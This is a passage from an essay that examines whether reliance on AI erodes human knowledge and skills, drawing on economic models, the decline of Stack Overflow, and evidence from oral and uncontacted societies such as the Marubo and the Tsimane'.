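In the model, people benefit from more accurate AI up to a point, after which the long-run loss of general knowledge outweighs the better advice. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose that a regulator first suspend AI advice until general knowledge has recovered, then allow it again with a permanent cap on its accuracy. If general knowledge is already high enough, the suspension is unnecessary.

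The suspension works only if knowledge is still above the tipping point that would exist without AI. Below that point, even a complete ban would not restore the lost knowledge.

This policy would be very hard to defend to a patient who got a worse diagnosis because of it. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that no company wants to make its own product worse, and that countries would have to agree on the cap and check that others kept to it. They prefer another remedy in the same model, improving the ways people pool what they know, which makes everyone better off and collapse less likely. However, the protection grows slowly with community size. For very large communities, each doubling in size raises the accuracy threshold by about the same amount. Some anthropologists have argued that small, isolated populations can lose skills for a similar reason, with Tasmania as the usual example.

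Pooling knowledge through AI may not work as well as pooling it between people. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. In the model, several specialised systems improved learning, but replacing them with a single global one made it worse in at least one respect. This is concerning because hundreds of millions of people ask the same few assistants.

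### Reasons the decline might stop

Everyone in the knowledge-collapse model is the same age and learns for the same reason. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model leaves out older people whose main purpose is to pass on what they know. Robbins draws on the grandmother hypothesis to argue that accurate AI advice gives these people no reason to stop teaching, because they aren't doing it to solve a problem of their own.

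In the equation, this sets a minimum for s. If older people always add at least 0.05 in the example above, X settles at about 1 instead of falling to zero. Knowledge no longer disappears, but the typical error is still twice what it was at the start, so the size of the minimum matters a lot. Robbins would raise the minimum by paying experienced doctors, lawyers, engineers and teachers to check AI systems' output and turn the mistakes they find into better standards and training material.

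This is a good argument against complete collapse, but the floor may not last. Today's older experts learned their work before AI assistants existed, but those of 2070 will have used them throughout their careers. If they learned less when they were young, they will have less to pass on. Trainees who have a chatbot may also not ask a retired nurse what she knows. Finally, old knowledge adds to s only if it is still true, so older experts can do more to preserve bedside manner than programming skills.

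People might also return to learning if AI advice got worse. Kallel and El Louadi predict that it eventually would, because AI systems draw on the general knowledge that people have stopped renewing. But in the formal model by Acemoglu and colleagues, AI advice stays equally accurate no matter how little general knowledge is left, so this correction can't occur.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) allows for model collapse, in which AI systems get worse because they learn from AI output instead of fresh human work. When the deterioration is severe and the task offers a high reward for human work, some people keep working without AI while others rely on it. When the deterioration is mild, everyone ends up using AI. So some people may keep a skill alive only because AI is visibly bad without them, and they may stop if developers solve that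 problem.

Individuals can also correct their own mistakes. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not make a population better off, because copiers add nothing new and their information goes out of date. The paradox remained when people could copy from AI, but disappeared when people whose copied answer had failed could go back and learn for themselves. To do this, people have to notice the failure, and in the Turkish maths experiment the students who had learned less from a chatbot didn't realise it.

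### Knowledge that AI discovers

AI systems now add to human knowledge, whether or not people study harder. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures biologists everywhere can use. In 2026, AI systems also produced proofs for long-open mathematical problems.

Kallel and El Louadi say that the knowledge-collapse model sets AI's own contribution at zero, which is true of its main version. Acemoglu and colleagues also analyse a version in which AI-generated data adds a fixed amount to s in every period, with the equation otherwise unchanged. Like Robbins's older people, this data prevents knowledge from falling to zero. More accurate advice still discourages human effort, so general knowledge ends up lower than it would if AI added the same amount but gave less accurate advice.

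They expect AI to produce real novelty where a machine can check the answer, as in games, the search for algorithms and formal proofs. The mathematics of 2026 fits that expectation but also suggests that AI's contribution can be large. In the example, if people added nothing and AI added 2 per period, X would settle at about 5.4, so the model predicts more shared knowledge than before AI existed. Treating AI's contribution as fixed is also unrealistic, because AI systems that give better advice will probably make more discoveries too.

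These discoveries narrow premise 5 more than they refute it. In the model, everybody automatically benefits from whatever enters the shared stock of knowledge, but a published proof doesn't make anyone better at mathematics until they study it. A society could therefore accumulate knowledge while fewer of its people understand it. Whether that matters depends on the field. A biologist can use a predicted protein structure without knowing how AlphaFold arrived at it, but somebody who has to calm a frightened patient can't use a skill that exists only in writing. No machine can check the answer in that kind of work either, so AI discoveries are least likely to make up for the lost skill there.

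### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Programmers have largely stopped asking each other questions in public. Stack Overflow, a website where they post and answer questions, was for years the main place to do this. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports the number of new questions recorded in the site's own database.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
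| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

AI can't explain the whole decline. The number of questions peaked in March 2014, and Poleg (2026), in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, stresses that this was long before generative AI. It fell by 39 percent between 2016 and 2022. The site also had a reputation for hostility. In a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49 percent met an obstacle such as being closed, ignored or voted down without explanation.

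But the fall of 92 percent between 2022 and 2025 was far steeper, and the evidence that ChatGPT contributed to it goes beyond timing. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity dropped by about 25 percent in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar platforms and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Posts about the most widely used programming languages fell the most, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). Those languages are presumably the ones ChatGPT handled best.

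The loss of knowledge is probably smaller than the loss of questions, because many of the missing questions would have come from beginners repeating earlier ones. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* cites research showing that newer users left first while experienced contributors stayed, and that the remaining questions were longer and harder. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that questions combining topics in a new way rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,672 a month, after ChatGPT came out.

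That encouraging result comes from data ending in 2023. The rise in original questions can't have lasted, because the entire site received 1,442 new questions in July 2026, fewer than the increase alone.

Programmers may still be solving the same problems in private chats and company documents. In that case the knowledge exists, but outsiders can't find it, and only the company running the chatbot may be able to learn from it. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) notes that total counts don't show which kinds of knowledge are disappearing. The site's roughly 24 million old questions remain available, though the answers will become less useful as software changes.

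Wikipedia's decline looks much milder. PPC Land reports that human traffic fell by 8 percent over a year, while traffic from automated programs collecting its pages rose by more than enough to make up the difference. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Lyu and colleagues, who found that people read and wrote articles less on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Robbins's objection might help explain why Wikipedia has declined less. People usually come to Stack Overflow because they are stuck, whereas people who write encyclopedia articles mostly want others to know about the subject. But the comparison is only suggestive, because it sets a fall in Wikipedia's readership against a fall in new questions on Stack Overflow.

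Stack Overflow is therefore good evidence that people share less when AI solves their immediate problem, but it is not evidence that programmers collectively know less or that the next generation will.

### Returning to work without AI

Several models from 2026 are about individual skill rather than shared knowledge, and about whether a society that relies on AI could go back to working without it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who do a task either alone or with AI. Someone working alone earns an amount equal to their skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. AI users all earn b, whatever their skill. Skill rises with unaided practice and fades with AI use. People occasionally look at someone else, and are more likely to copy those who earn more.

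If everyone starts as an expert, AI spreads only when b is above 1, meaning that AI is more useful than expert work. Going back is harder because someone who gives up AI after years of relying on it begins with almost no skill and earns very little. Giving up AI spreads only if these people's average skill over the time they go without it exceeds b. With Lambiotte's standard settings, this requires b to be below about 0.32. An AI system half as useful as an expert would therefore never have spread through a society of experts, but it could remain in use in a society that already depended on it.

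Whether people can go back after becoming dependent on AI depends on how fast they relearn skills. If they relearn twice as fast, the threshold for going back rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so they can do so even when AI is considerably more useful. The speed at which skills fade doesn't change either threshold, but faster fading makes it easier to become dependent. When b is 0.6, society tips into dependence once 71 percent of people use AI, but this share falls to 48 percent if skills fade four times as fast. This suggests that good retraining would do more to keep a return possible than slowing the loss of skill.

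In Lambiotte's model, a temporary advantage can cause lasting dependence on AI. Lambiotte raised b from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then lowered it again. None of the 20 simulated societies stayed dependent when the boost lasted 15 time units, but all of them did when it lasted 17. If people reconsidered their use of AI about once a week, 17 time units would be about four months. The model isn't fitted to any data, so this figure, like the numbers in the example above, isn't a forecast.

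Average skill is a poor guide to whether a society will recover lost skills. In one set of simulations, skill held by people who worked without AI counted about three times as much towards recovery as the same skill held by AI users, whose skill was fading. A minority who keep practising may therefore matter more to recovery than a survey of average ability would suggest.

Dependence is not inevitable in these models. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) adds the assumption that AI-assisted work becomes less valuable as more people produce it, because it all looks alike. If this effect is strong enough, people who use AI and people who don't can coexist, and society doesn't get stuck in dependence. More varied AI output weakens the effect, so an improvement most users would welcome could make dependence harder to reverse. Frigerio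 and colleagues also find that when people stick with one way of working for longer, society is less likely to get stuck, but it may divide into experts and people who can do little without AI.

The design of AI tools also affects whether losses build up. In Lambiotte's model, the range of b in which society can get stuck shrinks from 0.24 to 0.05 if skilled people also get noticeably better results from AI. This gives them a reason to keep their skill even while using AI.

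### Learning again from nothing

Lambiotte and Frigerio and colleagues assume that a person with no skill can always relearn by practising. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume instead that people need some skill to gain more, so someone with almost none improves extremely slowly, even if AI disappears. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) similarly concludes that after a long enough period of heavy AI use, removing AI isn't enough, and society has to rebuild the skill directly or change the conditions that support it.

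In simulations by Park and colleagues, human ability stays above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 as long as AI performs below 80 percent of an expert's level. Ability drops to 0.16 when AI reaches 90 percent. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI nearly doubles their ability, but only to about 0.31. Their ability stays above 0.5 only if they do at least two-fifths of their tasks unaided.

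Park and colleagues rightly describe the threshold as a hypothesis. They fitted the model to school maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as the measure of reliance on technology. Nearly all of those data predate ChatGPT, and many other things affected maths scores over the period. By their benchmark measure, leading AI models passed the threshold by 2024, so if the hypothesis is right, abilities should already be falling steeply in fields where people hand most of their work to AI.

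Park and colleagues' model is the most relevant to premise 5 because it includes newcomers, who replace 2 percent of the population at each step. In the main version, newcomers start with the existing population's average ability, so each group starts lower than the last. When the researchers gave every newcomer an ability of 0.5 instead, society still became dependent on AI, but more slowly. If people stopped practising afterwards, good early schooling would therefore delay the loss but not prevent it.

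Whether people can relearn a skill from nothing probably depends on the skill. Social skills are easier to relearn because children are born with basic social capacity and nearly all of them have people to practise with. But once the last people who know a rare craft have died, a beginner may have to invent it again. Park and colleagues found that recovery took almost three times as long when they set the ability to relearn from nothing at its lowest value instead of its highest. This is a good reason to keep apprenticeships and written instructions even for skills that seem obsolete.

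In these models, people can drop a skill as soon as it stops being useful, except where Park and colleagues tested mandatory practice. But schools still make children do long division, although calculators have been better at it for fifty years, and parents make children say sorry without considering whether it is useful. If adults keep insisting on practice, a generation can start with more skill than its parents use from day to day.

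## What oral and uncontacted communities show

Adults can insist on practice only if some of them still have the skill. A common reply to premise 5 is that somebody always will, because some peoples live without AI assistants, social media or even writing, and still bring up capable children. People who say this usually have one of three claims in mind:

- Some communities will keep their skills because they never use these technologies.
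- Oral societies prove that knowledge can pass on without writing or machines.
- Such communities could one day teach everyone else what they have lost.

Uncontacted peoples and oral societies are different groups. An uncontacted people avoids lasting dealings with outsiders. An oral society passes on most of its knowledge by speech and example, but its members may have had phones for years.

### Peoples who avoid outsiders

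The broadest count, in Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), is at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries. About 95 percent of them live in the Amazon, including 124 in Brazil. They know that other people exist and choose to stay away, often because earlier encounters brought violence and disease.

Nobody knows how many people belong to the 196 uncontacted groups. The uncontacted Hongana Manyawa, on the Indonesian island of Halmahera, number an estimated 500. If all 196 groups were that large, they would total 98,000 people, or about one in 80,000 worldwide.

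Survival International warns that more than 90 of the groups, slightly under half, could disappear within ten years if present threats continue. News reports such as *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (Grattan, 2025) rounded this to half. Survival International campaigns for these peoples, so it has a reason to stress the danger, and its forecast depends on its own judgement of how serious each threat is. Counts of the groups also vary. For Brazil's Javari Valley, the New York Times reported 19 fully isolated tribes in 2024, while *Sobrevivência de povos isolados na Amazônia depende de novas estratégias* (Rossini, 2026) mentions at least 14 identified groups.

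Other researchers also see a growing danger. *Vale do Javari* (Guaraldo, 2026) describes a study by several scientific institutions which found that organised crime is driving illegal mining, hunting and fishing in the valley. Disease makes any encounter risky. Survival International reports that it typically kills more than 80 percent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon.

Logging threatens nearly 65 percent of uncontacted groups, and mining threatens more than 40 percent. Social media influencers who go looking for these groups are also a danger, but chatbots are not.

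These communities will probably keep their skills if outsiders leave them alone, but it is far from certain that outsiders will. Even if the skills survive there, that refutes only the extreme version of the worry, in which every human being loses them. The social skills of people in the Javari Valley don't help a teenager in Leeds who can't settle a quarrel.

### How hunter-gatherer children learn

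Children in oral societies learn a great deal without books or lessons. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* (Lew-Levy, Reckin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 58 publications on hunting and gathering peoples from five continents. Parents take babies along on foraging trips and make them toy spears, baskets and digging sticks. Older children join mixed-age playgroups, where they act out what they have seen. Their play gradually turns into work, and the two can overlap, as when Mikea children in Madagascar dig up tubers and then throw them at each other.

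By the end of middle childhood, most of these children are good at collecting food. Hunting large animals takes much longer to learn. One study found that Ache men in Paraguay needed more than 35 years to become proficient, although they were strongest in their twenties.

Adults in several of these societies deliberately avoid instructing or correcting children, because they value what children learn first-hand. Anthropologists who count only deliberate, systematic instruction as teaching find hardly any there, but those who count anything an adult does to help a child learn, such as assigning a chore, find plenty.

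Some skills pass mainly from child to child. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, only children catch weaverbirds, and they learn how in their playgroups. Bira, Hewlett and Hagen (2026) observed 59 children in southern Ethiopia for two hours each (*Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*). Koygu children, whose families hunt, fish and grow some crops, learned more from other children, while children of the neighbouring Nyangatom herders learned more from parents and other adults.

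Bira and colleagues also looked at what people teach. They call knowledge opaque if a learner can't work it out by watching, as with marriage rules, social norms and medicinal plants. Teaching was 15 percentage points more likely than other ways of learning to involve opaque knowledge. It was less likely to involve skills that are difficult but visible, such as making a boat. Two hours is a short time to watch a child, and some adults may have taught more because a researcher was there. But if the pattern holds generally, social norms are among the things children most need another person to explain.

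Knowledge that few people hold is easier to lose. *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo* notes that the BaYaka share knowledge of plants for foraging across the whole camp, but share medicinal uses only within families. A remedy that only one family knows could therefore be lost with that family.

Two studies in the review by Lew-Levy and colleagues found that years at school made no significant difference to how well children foraged. School must have taken up a lot of time they could have spent practising, so children can apparently lose some practice without a measurable loss of skill.

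Oral societies show that people can pass on a demanding way of life without writing or machines, which critics of AI don't usually deny. These critics argue that people need each other, and hunter-gatherer children spend most of the day within sight of other people. Oral societies are therefore better evidence for premise 4 than against it.

### Stories about a rising sea

Spoken knowledge may also last far longer than most scholars have thought. *Aboriginal Memories of Inundation of the Australian Coast* (Nunn and Reid, 2015) argues that some Aboriginal Australian stories have lasted more than 7,000 years. Scholars usually estimate that the memory of a real event survives for 500 to 800 years at most, because storytellers keep embellishing it.

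Stories gathered from 21 places around the Australian coast describe land that disappeared under the sea. In one, an ancestral figure called Ngurunduri chases his two runaway wives as they cross to Kangaroo Island on foot. He makes the sea rise and drown them, and the water never goes down again.

Nunn and Reid worked out how much lower the sea would have to be for each story to be true, then looked up when it last stood at that level. People could have walked or waded to Kangaroo Island when the sea was about 32 to 35 metres lower, as it last was between about 10,000 and 11,000 years ago. The sea around Australia reached roughly its present level about 7,000 years ago, so by this method most of the stories are older than that, though two of the 21 could be recent.

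This method dates the event a story describes, and the story itself could be much younger. If someone had looked across at Kangaroo Island 500 years ago and invented a tale about people walking there, the calculation would still give at least 10,000 years. Nunn and Reid accept that people sometimes invent stories to explain a landscape, and that nobody can prove how old these particular stories are. They also discuss David Henige's objection that claims of great age are impossible to disprove. Europeans wrote the stories down only after 1788, sometimes at second hand.

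Nunn and Reid reply that similar stories come from all around the continent, each fitted to the local coast, and that they know of none in which the sea retreats. That makes it unlikely that the stories all grew from one invention. People in different places could still have invented them separately, because anyone who can see an island from a beach may wonder whether people once walked to it.

If the stories are that old, careful checking may explain how they survived. Among Aboriginal people today, a man may teach his children the stories of his country, while his sister's children are responsible for judging whether his son has learned them properly. Nunn and Reid caution that this custom may not go back thousands of years. It depends on several relatives spending time together, so it would weaken if they stopped.

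A few very old stories also reveal little about how safe oral knowledge is in general. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations of 25 years. Suppose that each story has a 1 percent chance of dropping out in every generation. The share that survives is then:

0.99<sup>400</sup> ≈ 0.018

That is about 18 stories out of every 1,000. Researchers can collect the 18, but they have no way of counting the rest.

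### Tools that Tasmania lost

The same rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmania had only a few thousand inhabitants, and their set of tools was one of the simplest ever recorded. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but that both practices had largely ended by about 3,500 years ago.

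The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that Tasmania lost complex tools because it had too few learners. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners are lucky or gifted and do better. The more people try, the better the best copy is likely to be. Average skill changes in each generation by:

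b × (ln N + 0.577) − a

Here N is the number of learners, a is how far a typical copy falls short, and b is how much copies vary. Skill holds steady when the expression equals zero, so N must be e<sup>(a ÷ b − 0.577)</sup>. A community needs about 620 learners if a is seven times b, and about 1,670 if the skill is slightly harder to copy and a is eight times b. A small population could therefore lose its hardest skills while keeping its simple ones.

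Critics have disputed both the model and the example. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the tools hunter-gatherers make depend mainly on their environment, and that the Tasmanians had the tools they needed. Some archaeologists think they stopped eating fish because getting seals and other foods was a better use of their time. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) objected that learners can't always identify and copy the most skilled person, and that the evidence linking population size to complex technology is weak.

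Other findings favour Henrich. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten societies in the Pacific and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools. In a laboratory experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013), larger groups were better at preserving a complicated task. These findings make Henrich's mechanism believable, but Tasmania is a doubtful example of it.

If the mechanism is real, an uncontacted group of a hundred people may lose a difficult craft because too few children take it up, even without social media. Social skills are probably less at risk, because everyone in a small group practises them every day. The debate about Tasmania concerns tools and offers no evidence that Tasmanians' social skills declined.

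### Plant knowledge among the Tsimane'

Researchers rarely manage to measure a loss of traditional knowledge while it is happening. Victoria Reyes-García and colleagues (2013) did so among the Tsimane', who farm, fish and hunt in the Bolivian Amazon. They collected data from 1,151 people in 2000 and 2009 on the uses each person knew for wild plants.

Adults reported fewer uses in the later period. The decline ranged from 9 percent among women to 26 percent among people living near towns, or roughly 1 to 3 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, half the reported uses would be gone in about 23 years.

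AI can't have caused this loss of plant knowledge, and social media had hardly reached Tsimane' villages by 2009. The loss was greater near towns, so markets, paid work and shop-bought goods are more likely causes. Reyes-García and colleagues suggest that the Tsimane' may be abandoning knowledge that no longer seems useful in their current way of life. People who report fewer uses for a plant might still recognise it if they needed it, so practical ability could have declined less than the number of reported uses.

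The Tsimane' case is strong evidence that an oral society can lose knowledge within a decade, even while its members live close together. It also shows that a similar loss in another society would be hard to attribute to the internet, because the other causes are usually present before the internet is.

### The Marubo and Starlink

The Marubo, about 2,000 people in the Javari Valley, pass on their history by word of mouth. Their villages began to receive Starlink satellite internet in September 2023. Jack Nicas described the results in a June 2024 New York Times story.

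Tsainama Marubo, aged 73, complained that young people had become lazy and less interested in making dyes and jewellery. Alfredo Marubo, who leads an association of villages, feared that the tribe would lose its oral history, because people were so absorbed in their phones that some didn't talk to their own families. He was most upset that young men were sharing pornographic videos.

The internet also brought large benefits, and Tsainama followed her complaint with "please don't take our internet away." Someone with a venomous snake bite may need a helicopter quickly, and villagers used to relay the request by radio from one village to the next. Now they can call directly, and Enoque Marubo, the leader who helped bring Starlink, said this had already saved lives. Teachers send lessons to pupils in other villages, and families keep in touch with distant relatives.

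Marubo leaders limited internet access because people who don't hunt, fish or plant don't eat. They switched it on for two hours in the morning and five in the evening, and all day on Sundays. Seven hours a day is generous, but everyone goes offline at the same time, which families in large cities can't easily arrange. This way, no one has to put down their phone while all their friends are still using theirs.

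Other outlets turned Nicas's brief mentions of pornography into a story about addiction. TMZ, an entertainment site, claimed in a headline that Starlink had left the tribe addicted to porn. Nicas replied in a second article that the Marubo were not addicted and that there had been no hint of it in the forest.

In May 2025 the Marubo tribe, Enoque Marubo and Flora Dutra, a Brazilian who had helped arrange its internet connection, sued the New York Times, TMZ and Yahoo for defamation, seeking at least $180 million from each company. The court dropped Yahoo from the case in early September and dismissed the remaining claims on 16 September, according to The Independent's *Judge dismisses Indigenous Amazon tribe's lawsuit against the New York Times*. MyNewsLA's *NYT Wins Dismissal of Defamation, Other Claims in Amazonian Tribe Suit* (2025) adds that the judge, Tiana Murillo, granted anti-SLAPP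 motions, which let a court end a suit over speech on public matters early. Murillo found that the Times had not called the tribe addicted, and declined to decide whether the coverage was disrespectful. The ruling concerned free speech, so it is not evidence of how the internet affected the Marubo.

The Marubo had also used the internet for longer than Nicas's story implied. In 404 Media's *‘Remote’ Amazonian Tribes Have Been Using the Internet for a Long Time*, the anthropologist Javier Ruedas explains that many families have a second home in Atalaia do Norte, where children go to school and get online. Marubo people used Orkut, a social network that closed in 2014, and then moved to Facebook. In 2009, elders were already worried about outside influence on family life.

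This makes it harder to blame Starlink for what the elders describe. Children who spend years at school in town have less time to learn dye-making, with or without internet at home. Religion may also play a part. *Entradas sem autorização no Vale do Javari expõem Marubo a riscos sanitários* (Santos, 2026) reports that federal prosecutors are investigating unauthorised entries to the territory and religious pressure on Marubo customs. Alfredo and Enoque lead rival associations, so each has a political reason to stress one side.

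Nobody seems to have tested whether young Marubo know fewer stories or crafts than their parents did at the same age. Tsainama described a loss of interest nine months after the antennas arrived, which is too soon for knowledge to have been lost. An uninterested 15-year-old can still learn to make the dye at 30, if someone who knows how is still alive to teach her.

### Whether they could restore what others lose

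Visiting an uncontacted people to learn from them could kill them. Grattan quotes Subhra Bhattacharjee, head of the Forest Stewardship Council, as saying that they could die of a cold that others get over in a week. Much of what they know also concerns their own forest, and a hunter who has lived among a hundred relatives can't teach a city-dweller how to calm a stranger on a crowded train.

People may be able to develop the most basic abilities without anyone to copy. Until the 1970s, most deaf children in Nicaragua lived among hearing relatives, apart from each other, and communicated with gestures that only their families understood. Then special schools in Managua brought large numbers of them together. The teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish, with little success. The children pooled their gestures in the playground and on the school bus, and developed them into what is now Nicaraguan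 Sign Language.

Younger children then made the language more systematic. Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) asked deaf people who had entered the community at different times to retell a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a street. The earliest group mostly showed the rolling and the downward movement in one gesture, as hearing people do. Those who arrived later, as young children, more often used one sign for rolling and another for the direction. Languages generally build sentences from separate parts like these, and no adult had taught the children to do it.

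This is good evidence that basic social capacity doesn't depend on each generation teaching the next. But the children had spent years isolated without a language, and they could build one only after they met. If devices ever kept young children apart to a similar extent, an inborn readiness to communicate would not be enough.

The language also developed slowly, and the first generation missed some of it. Jennie Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested whether signers understood that someone can hold a false belief, for example about where an object is. Adults who had grown up with the earliest form of the language had few signs for thinking and knowing, and did poorly. Some of them improved over the next two years as they learned more such signs. So even a skill that seems as basic as understanding other people depends partly on words that earlier speakers worked out. Reassuringly, the improvement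 suggests that people can catch up as adults.

The children built a new language rather than recreating Spanish or any existing sign language. Similarly, a generation that never heard the story of Ngurunduri would no doubt tell stories, but not that one, and inborn capacity would not bring back a forgotten remedy. If people forgot how to apologise, though, their children would probably work out some way of making up after a quarrel.

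Most of the skills at issue survive among people much closer than the Amazon, such as grandparents, nurses, and neighbours who seldom look at a phone. In Lambiotte's model, recovery depends heavily on a minority who keep practising within the same society, where others can see and copy them.

### Living peoples as a reserve for others

There is also a moral objection to relying on such communities, because it means expecting them to stay as they are so that people elsewhere can take risks with their own skills. Fiona Watson of Survival International told Grattan that uncontacted peoples are contemporary societies that avoid outsiders on purpose, not "lost tribes" frozen in time. Enoque Marubo has called it primitive to insist that Indigenous people keep away from technology, because they have a right to decide their own future.

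Governments should protect the land of people who want to be left alone, whether or not outsiders ever learn anything from them. But this may not be enough to preserve offline communities, because people who are free to choose may choose the internet. The Marubo were uncontacted until rubber tappers reached them in the late nineteenth century, and Enoque now says that they can't live without the internet.

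Outsiders can help a community without making its decisions, for instance by paying for recordings or apprenticeships it has asked for. A 15-year-old Marubo girl told Nicas that she wanted to be a dentist in São Paulo. Her community may want her to learn the old crafts first, but she and the community should decide that themselves.
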